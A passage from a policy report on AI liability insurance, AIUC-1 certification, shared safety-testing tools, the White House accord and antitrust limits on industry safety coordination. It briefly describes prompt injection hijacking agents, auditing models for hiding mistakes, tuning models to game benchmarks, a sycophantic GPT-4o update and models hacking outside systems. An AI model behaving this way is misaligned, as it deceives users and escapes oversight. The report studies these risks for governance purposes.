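### Exclusions and specialist policies in 2026

For years, insurers covered many AI losses without meaning to. A general liability policy that paid for injuries to customers usually did not mention AI, so it paid whether or not AI had contributed to the injury. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

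In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines broadly enough to include systems that produce text, images or code. Lyons expects disputes about how widely such wording applies. For example, a furniture maker might use a chatbot to write assembly instructions, and a badly assembled shelf might then fall on a customer. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the furniture maker could argue that the shelf caused it.

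Several large insurers have filed exclusions of their own, and Trout and colleagues wrote in July that American regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Lawsuits give insurers a reason to be cautious. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from the year before. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

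But policies that did not mention AI were still more common than policies that excluded it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September report that had a similar finding and warned that the omission could lead to disputed claims.

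A few insurers now sell explicit AI cover, either as an addition to a cyber policy or on its own. The separate policies cover losses such as data leaks, copyright infringement and "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Their limits of up to $50 million may be enough for a medium-sized company, but Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much. They also describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

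### AIUC-1 and the SOC 2 pairing

AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. It offers the standard as a package with audits and liability cover (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, covering data leakage and financial losses caused by hallucinations. Traditional insurers back the policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

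An assessment starts with choosing which agents to examine, usually those with the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes a rival standard. AIUC staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help close them. They then attack the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. According to Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai heads, the tests cover hallucinations, data leakage, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the agent.

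Schellman collects the audit evidence and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, and the British standards body BSI also offers the certification.

AIUC revises the standard and repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full set of controls needs a new audit each year. Because an agent can still change between tests, an insurer could also require notice of any material change.

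The SOC 2 examination that the AICPA and AIUC pair with AIUC-1 testing covers different weaknesses. A SOC 2 examiner might confirm that only authorised staff can open a customer database, while an AIUC-1 test might show that a stranger can persuade the agent to reveal its contents. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, claims that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. If she is even roughly right, an underwriter can learn little about how an agent will fail from a SOC 2 report alone.

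AIUC-1 is also more specific than the older standards. It sets scores that an agent must reach to pass and names safeguards against hallucinations. The international standard ISO 42001 mainly covers how a company manages AI and does not mention hallucinations. The US government's voluntary AI framework recommends ways to reduce them but sets no pass mark.

AIUC writes the standard, helps customers meet it, runs the tests, awards the certificate and sells the insurance. This is a weakness because AIUC partly judges its own work. Selling insurance could offset the conflict of interest by giving AIUC a financial reason to test rigorously, but other insurers back the policies, so the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Schellman adds some independence because it does not advise the companies it audits, but it does not run the technical tests.

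By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published evidence that AIUC-1 certification reduces losses, or figures for how much it lowers premiums. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insurance can push companies towards better practices, but he was making a prediction about a product his company sells. To test it, insurers could compare claims from certified and uncertified companies with similar agents and levels of use. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

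### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of premiums in claims than the market average. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They attribute this partly to better selection of customers and better security advice. But they sorted the insurers by the same ratio they were comparing, so luck alone would produce some gap. Higher premiums would also improve an insurer's ratio without preventing any attacks.

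In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the whole economy rose by about 250%. Insurers may have helped limit losses, or the companies that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

Insurers have used verification for electrical products since 1894, when American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to study the fire hazards of electricity and test equipment. UL's mark became an informal requirement for getting insurance and for selling products in many shops, and building codes later required certified products. In 1996, UL introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 that year to about 46,000 in 2019, but many other things changed over that period, so the whole fall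 cannot be attributed to UL. UL's main advantage over AI certifiers is that simple electrical products, such as toasters, do not receive software updates that change how they behave.

Medicine offers another encouraging example. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and recommended new practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. How much the insurers contributed to that improvement is again uncertain, but pooling claims revealed patterns that no single hospital could have seen. AI insurers could do the same if they were willing to share data with competitors.

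Trout's 2025 review also found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased harm, while insurance against severe pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. Insurers may put more work into prevention when one customer could cost them a great deal. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

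Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. Research that Trout cites found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden, and that insurers coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on treating staff fairly. An AI insurer with the same attitude might prefer that nobody record worrying test results. Competition can also weaken standards, because an insurer that demands a rigorous audit may lose business to one that asks for a questionnaire.

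### Pricing with few past losses

Insurers normally set prices from years of claims. Few AI claims exist, many lawsuits end in private settlements, and data about last year's agents may be a poor guide to this year's. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests to fill the gap:

expected loss = cost of one failure × chance of failure per use × number of uses

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year. In 10,000 realistic test conversations, it wrongly promises a refund 20 times. If one wrong promise in 20 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $500, the expected loss is

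$500 × (0.002 × 0.05) × 1,000,000 = $50,000 a year

With a 20% profit margin, the premium would be $50,000 ÷ 0.8 = $62,500. The risk is real, since Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The method also lets an insurer charge different premiums to two companies whose agents use the same model, because their safeguards may differ.

Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. If the 10,000 conversations contained no case of the chatbot encouraging a suicidal customer, the rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 cases in a million conversations. Red-teaming can show how bad a failure might be, but not how often it will happen.

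Nuclear insurance offers some hope that experts can price rare events. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated about one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000 years. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be roughly the right order of magnitude. But those insurers had engineers inspecting plants that changed slowly. AI underwriters would need similar access to systems that can change in a week.

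### One model failing for many customers

Insurance works best when losses are independent and have a known maximum, two of the conditions that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) takes from earlier research. When many companies use the same AI model, their losses may not meet either condition.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If instead all 1,000 companies use the same model and the only danger is a hidden defect in it, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and claims totaling $10 billion in the other year. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs 100 times that amount ready to pay, and adding customers would make its position worse.

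Real markets fall between these extremes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models for more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, so a faulty update at any of them could affect thousands of insured companies. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too ready to flatter and agree with users, and the company withdrew it about a week later. Many companies keep a second provider's model as a backup, which helps if the first model goes offline but not if it gives harmful answers that nobody notices.

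Insurers currently manage this danger with low limits and by excluding losses that start with the underlying model, but such an exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent gives a customer false tax advice, the cause could be the model, the company's instructions or an outdated document the agent consulted. To find out, an investigator would have to run the same request on the model alone and examine records of what the agent did. A certificate that requires good records could therefore help settle claims, even if it did nothing to prevent them.

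AIUC-1 does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models. An insurer could hold certificates for all 1,000 customers and still know nothing about a defect in the model they share that could bankrupt it. To check for such a defect, the insurer would need an audit of the model's developer, and it could split the cost with other insurers exposed to the same model. An AAL-2 audit would cost little compared with a $10 billion loss, though it might not find the defect.

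### Losses larger than any insurer

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. Better verification might make a disaster on that scale less likely, but it would not give insurers enough money to cover one.

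The gap also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A $20 billion insurance policy would do little to close the gap unless the insurer also made the disaster less likely.

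The American nuclear industry shares its risk in layers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the plant operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Operators also created a mutual insurer, which they own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and the mutual can give discounts for good results.

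Frontier developers could form a mutual too, but it would have only about a dozen members, most of them building similar products. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would want an independent estimate of the risk first. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### Whether to make cover compulsory

Trout argues for compulsory insurance only against catastrophes. Customers already punish a developer whose chatbot makes frequent small mistakes, which gives it a reason to fix them. But customers cannot see whether a developer has reduced a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. A company racing its rivals may not want to spend money on reducing it, and founders of young companies tend to be optimistic. Trout therefore proposes requiring a few large developers to insure catastrophic risks with a single specialised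 insurer, ideally a mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers.

Trout works for AIUC, but the company did not fund the research. He doubts that the government needs to intervene in the market for ordinary AI product insurance, where AIUC sells its policies, so his argument is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

Compulsory insurance could give verifiers some of the power they lack today. METR, for example, depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, the insurer could demand access to its models, records and staff before agreeing to cover it. The insurer could also send inspectors back during the year and raise the premium if the developer ignored their findings.

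One objection to a mutual insurer run by the leading developers is that its premiums would be largely a matter of judgement, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. A premium set too low would make a dangerous developer look safe, while one set too high could keep smaller companies out of the market, which the leading developers might not mind. The members would also own the organisation that inspects them, which is a closer tie than paying an auditor's fee.

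The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because government regulators also oversee nuclear plants and can shut them down. Lawmakers who required AI developers to buy insurance might feel less need to create a regulator with that power. Insurance is also poorly suited to deliberate misuse. A developer's premium does not deter terrorists, although it would still give the developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

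The worst form of mandatory insurance would require every AI company to hold some cover. Companies would look for the cheapest policy that satisfied the law, and insurers would have little reason to spend money inspecting thousands of small customers. A requirement limited to catastrophic risks is more promising, but only if the insurer has a legal right to inspect, independent directors and enough of its own money at stake. A cautious first step would be to require frontier developers to seek a quote from an independent insurer and publish the reasons for any refusal. Those reasons would show what evidence insurers lack before the law made anyone depend on their judgement.

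## Why developers adopt or resist shared tools and outside checks

In late 2026, few laws or insurance policies forced frontier developers to let outsiders check their models, so the decision was still mostly theirs. Developers have accepted shared testing tools more readily than outside checks. A company can run a shared tool in private and ignore the result, but an outside verifier may learn the company's secrets and publish something the company dislikes.

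### Four shared tools

Inspect is free software for building and running evaluations. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives each task to the model and runs any tools it needs, and a "scorer" that marks the outcome. The software logs every step, so another team can see how the model reached its answer. Two teams with the same Inspect files can run the same test on different models, but they must still decide how large a budget to allow and what score is acceptable.

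Petri automates the search for bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". One AI model, the auditor, generates a scenario and simulates the user and the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery. Petri's first release included 111 instructions and 36 traits to score. Researchers can explore many situations quickly, but the scores depend heavily on which models act as auditor and judge.

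AILuminate is a benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and uses software to judge whether each reply breaks the rules. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades are relative to reference models, so "good" means that the chatbot gave about as many bad replies as those models did, not that it is safe for a particular use.

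Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with a checklist about how a company manages its AI. The original version tested conventional systems, such as those that score loan applications, for fairness and robustness. A companion tool called Moonshot covers language models. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and it is usually a first-party check because companies run it on their own systems.

The table separates use in research and product testing from use in decisions about releasing a model.

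| Tool | Who maintains it | Use in research and product testing | Use in release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Britain's AISI, which released it in 2024, with Meridian Labs | AISI's own evaluations; METR's time horizons; Epoch AI's benchmarks | Indirect: AISI tests some models before release and reports flaws to developers |
| Petri | Anthropic, at its release in October 2025 | A comparison of 14 models; studies of evaluation awareness | Anthropic used versions of it in its pre-release assessments of Claude models; AISI used an early copy to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
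| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Published grades for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | No developer appears to have said that a release depended on its grade |
| AI Verify | A foundation set up by Singapore's government in 2023 | Trials with companies including DBS Bank, Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines | Mainly tests of business products, with no known effect on a frontier release |

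The clearest example of a developer using one of these tools before a release is Anthropic's use of its own tool, Petri, but Petri was only one of many sources of evidence. No frontier developer appears to have promised to hold back a model that scores badly on a shared tool.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

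- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

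The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that a law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the accord showed the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

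The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force agreed on several with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January.

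A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan notes that no date has been set for finishing the work. The auditor may also start a month before the standards it is supposed to apply are ready. It could spend that month commenting on drafts, but would then be judging rules it had helped to write. Each company also appears to set its own standards, so six favourable audits could be based on six different sets of standards.

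The accord does not settle what happens when a company disputes a finding. In Desai's example, an evaluator discovers a serious security flaw and the developer presses for a narrower scope. If the evaluator gives in, the board committee never learns about the flaw it was supposed to fix.

Some developers have also supported rules that would bind their rivals. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, the same month that Amodei called for embedded evaluators. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a law to a promise, because a law would slow its rivals too. But a developer also risks little by supporting a bill that may never pass.

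### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

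Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government to be involved. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new AI rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

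By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the target as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

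Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Like SAFA, FINRA is private, but US law requires most stockbroking firms to join it, and a federal regulator supervises it and approves its rules. Expulsion from FINRA can put a stockbroker out of business, while a developer that left SAFA might lose only some goodwill.

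Another dispute concerned who would have to take part. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many developers of openly published models, though SAFA's rules might cover them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the founders would write standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, but his concern about who writes the rules is reasonable.

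SAFA could also bring verifiers closer to developers. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, although they had not approached everyone on it. If SAFA accredited auditors while Barnes advised it, she could help set the rules for METR and its competitors. Even so, an industry body that published a common definition of a competent auditor would fill one of the accord's largest gaps.

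### Secrets, delay and lawsuits

Concern about trade secrets led Anthropic to redact much of METR's November assessment, and fear of theft makes developers reluctant to share a model's weights. Shared tools raise these problems less often, since a company can run Inspect on its own computers and send nothing out. But if another developer ran Petri with a Claude model as the judge, through Anthropic's ordinary service, it would be sending transcripts of its unreleased model to a competitor. It could choose a different judge, but its scores would then be harder to compare with Anthropic's.

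Checks also take time from the people who know the model best, often in the busiest weeks before release. The fee may be the smallest part of the cost. If a new model would bring in $90 million a month, a three-week audit that held up its release would postpone about $63 million of sales, over a hundred times the top estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Customers might also move to a rival that released first. This helps explain why evaluators such as Apollo Research have sometimes had less than a week with a new model.

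A developer can reduce the delay by giving the verifier early versions during training and leaving only a short check for the end. The verifier must then confirm that its earlier findings still apply to the final model. Reviews of security and management do not have to wait for a release.

Written findings can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose an auditor warns in March that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, a user is hurt in May, and the company fixes the problem in June. The report would help the user's family show that the company knew about the problem. Without an audit, the company could more plausibly deny knowing. Internal warnings create the same risk. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

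A lawyer may therefore advise a company to commission the check through its law firm and keep the results confidential. American courts often protect communications made to obtain legal advice. The company could still use the check to find and repair faults, but customers and insurers would have no results to rely on. The evidence that companies avoid AI audits for this reason is indirect and comes mainly from cyber insurance, where lawyers have helped keep damaging findings hidden.

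### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrain competition. Courts treat "naked" restraints, such as price-fixing, as illegal almost automatically. They judge many other agreements by their actual effect on competition, under a standard called the "rule of reason".

Most joint work on safety standards falls into antitrust law's more lenient category, according to The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, a newsletter by the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp. About 600 private bodies set standards in the United States, and courts usually defer to them. In one leading case, a court upheld an organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators, partly because they gave manufacturers reasonable requirements in advance. Members of such a body may also agree not to use a product the body has identified as unsafe.

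The newsletter also describes abuses that courts have punished. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel pipes for electric wiring packed a vote at a fire-safety organisation to keep plastic pipes out of its code, regardless of their merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get a standards body to disapprove a rival's valve. A body like SAFA would face the same danger if its founders could vote down a test that favoured open models.

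Pacts to slow development are much riskier. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of this kind, according to a newsletter post by Hetzscholdt (2026). Hetzscholdt considers a naked agreement to restrain innovation unlikely to survive in court, because profit-seeking rivals cannot be trusted to choose the right pace. The lawsuit is only an accusation, but it gives company lawyers a reason for caution.

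AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports similar doubts from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, and is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrower bipartisan Senate bill from July that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

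Most specialists on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted official guidance. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One panellist warned against letting regulators weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when engineers claimed that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. The panellist also preferred guidance to a law because guidance is easier to withdraw when technology changes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already updating their guidelines on collaboration between rivals, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

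Competition law therefore gives developers little reason to avoid an audit. A developer that hires a verifier or runs Inspect on its own has made no agreement with a rival. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Developers need more care when a shared verifier handles their confidential information, because they must not learn one another's prices or release dates through it.

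### Tests that companies do not trust

A shared test can be unfair to a model if the test's harness does not suit it. A company might train its coding agent to edit files with one set of commands, while the test offers different ones. The agent could then fail tasks that it would complete for a customer. OpenAI's request that evaluators run a baseline test in Codex is partly a response to this problem. Inspect can now run several developers' own coding agents inside its tests, which helps measure each model at its best. But if every model uses a different harness, a difference in scores may come from the harness rather than the model.

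Companies may also distrust a rival's tool, such as Anthropic's Petri. Anthropic knows Petri's instructions and its own models better than anyone else, and could unintentionally train Claude to do well on Petri's tests. A judge model might also give higher scores to answers written in its own style. Rivals can inspect and change Petri's code, which partly addresses this concern, but they would need to agree on the same changes to compare results.

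Rivals can cooperate despite such doubts. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic adapted an early version of Petri for the exercise. OpenAI cautioned that the two companies were not aiming for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models much better. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rubio-Licht reports that the proposal covers models before release, which would go much further because unreleased models reveal more about a company's plans.

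Companies can prepare too well for public tests. In April 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. It reached second place, but the version Meta released publicly ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. The ranking measured which answers people liked, not safety, but companies would be just as tempted to submit specially tuned models for a safety grade that affected sales. A company that expects its rivals to cheat may also see no point in taking part honestly.

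### Weak demand from customers

Customers quickly notice if a model is slow or expensive, but they may never find out whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The people harmed by such an attack may not be customers. A bank buying a coding assistant, for example, has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect a hospital.

Even a government with a strong interest in security may not require developers to publish safety evidence. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI published a short report the following month. The case shows that a developer could win a large customer before publishing safety evidence, though the department may have seen such evidence privately.

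### Why safe developers do not simply volunteer

According to a well-known economic argument, this problem should solve itself. Suppose five developers sell models that differ only in safety. Fully informed customers would pay $5 million a year in total for the safest, $4 million for the next, and so on down to $1 million. If no developer discloses how safe its model is, each earns the average, $3 million.

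The safest developer can earn $2 million more by proving how safe it is. Customers then know that the remaining four are worth $2.5 million on average, so the second-safest developer also gains by disclosing. The table shows each step.

| Developer's true value | Average of developers still silent, including this one | Gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| $4 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
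| $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

Eventually only the least safe developer stays silent about its safety, so customers can infer that it is the least safe. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen without a law, but only if checks are cheap and accurate and customers assume the worst of any company that refuses one.

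The cost of an audit can stop the process early. If an audit costs $1.2 million, the two safest developers still buy one, but the third-safest would gain only $1 million from it, so it stays silent. Customers can no longer tell that developer from the least safe one. If an audit costs $2.1 million, no developer buys one.

Unreliable audits have a similar effect. Suppose customers know that audits are unreliable, so they move their estimate only halfway from the average towards the auditor's figure. The safest developer would then expect to earn $4 million after an audit instead of $5 million. Its gain from the audit would fall to $1 million, less than the audit's $1.2 million cost, so even the safest developer would not buy one.

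The process can also fail when checks are free and perfect. Suppose customers who make up half of all spending do not notice missing reports and assume that any silent developer is average. If the $2 million developer stays silent, these customers pay it at a rate of $3 million a year, and the rest pay at a rate of $1.5 million. Because each group is half the market, the developer earns $2.25 million a year, compared with $2 million if it discloses.

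The economist Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, producers put them on low-fat salad dressings voluntarily but left them off many fattier ones. Once every dressing had to carry a label, the fattiest ones lost sales. Some shoppers had evidently not treated a missing label as a warning, and the safety of an AI model is much harder to measure and understand than fat content.

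In frontier AI, a customer also cannot be sure that a developer's refusal of an audit means danger, because a careful developer might refuse out of fear for its trade secrets. Signing the White House accord does not show which companies are careful either, because signing was easy for careful and careless ones alike.

### Procurement rules

A large buyer can discourage silence by refusing to buy from developers without a suitable report. In the example with a $1.2 million audit, the $2 million developer would stay silent if audits were optional. If all its customers required an audit, it would pay for one and keep $0.8 million a year rather than lose every sale. The least safe developer would have to improve or leave the market.

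Under a US government programme called FedRAMP, companies that want to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally need an independent security assessment, and several agencies can rely on the same one. The requirement creates steady demand for assessors, and reusing assessments saves suppliers from answering the same questions repeatedly. But the process has often been slow and expensive, which favours large suppliers, and the supplier usually pays its own assessor.

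A buyer of AI should specify what the assessor must test, how much access the assessor needs and what would make the report expire. Otherwise the buyer will reward developers for getting the cheapest certificate. A purchase rule applies only to the product on sale, unless the buyer also asks about models the developer uses internally. A government that badly wants the newest model may waive its rule, especially if only three or four companies can supply one.

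### Common access terms and joint funding

Standard contracts would save time. A developer that works with four evaluators may have to negotiate confidentiality, publication and computing costs four times. A common contract could settle most of these terms in advance, so the parties would only need to discuss the systems and dates. It would also make unusual restrictions easier to spot. If every other developer lets evaluators publish after 30 days, a developer that demands 180 days would have to explain why.

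Common terms do not make the information less sensitive, so they work best alongside secure rooms, limited accounts and narrow redactions. Developers should also avoid agreeing on a maximum fee for evaluators, because rivals can break competition law by jointly holding down a supplier's fees as well as by jointly raising prices.

Joint funding is most useful for tools that everyone can share. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $6 million a year to maintain and is worth $1 million a year to each of 12 developers. The tests are worth twice what they cost, but no developer would pay for them alone, and each would like the others to pay. A $500,000 levy on each developer would solve that problem. Basing the levy on revenue would be easier on small developers, and multi-year commitments would make it harder for a company to withdraw its money after a bad result.

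Hassabis's plan for industry funding would need independent directors and published rules for choosing tests, to keep the largest contributors from steering the tests away from their own weaknesses. Joint funding also does little to prevent delay, because even free tests take staff time and may find something that postpones a release.

### Neutral maintenance and private tests

Developers are more likely to trust a tool if none of them owns it. MLCommons and AISI are more neutral than a single developer, but AI companies belong to MLCommons, and AISI works for a government and depends on developers' goodwill for access. The *Allied Tube* case shows why the rules for making decisions matter as much as who maintains the tool. A neutral body should prevent any one industry group from packing a vote, publish its reasons for changing a test, and let a company appeal if it thinks a test treats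 its model unfairly.

Keeping some questions private makes a public benchmark harder to game. AILuminate uses one set of prompts for practice and a hidden set for official grades. If a model gives bad replies to 1% of the practice prompts but 6% of equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably learned the practice set too well. The maintainer can publish old questions as it replaces them, so outsiders can judge their quality without seeing the next test.

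Hidden questions pass through the developer's servers during a test, so they need the same protection, by contract or secure hardware, as a verifier's own questions. Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the questions. If a developer suspects that faulty questions caused a bad grade, an independent referee could examine a sample without showing it to the developer.

None of these measures removes the fear of lawsuits. American aviation law offers one possible model. Courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep an auditor's opinions out of court while leaving test records and internal messages available. The rule would have to require the developer to report serious findings promptly to a regulator, because otherwise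 a company could gain legal protection for a danger it had decided not to fix.
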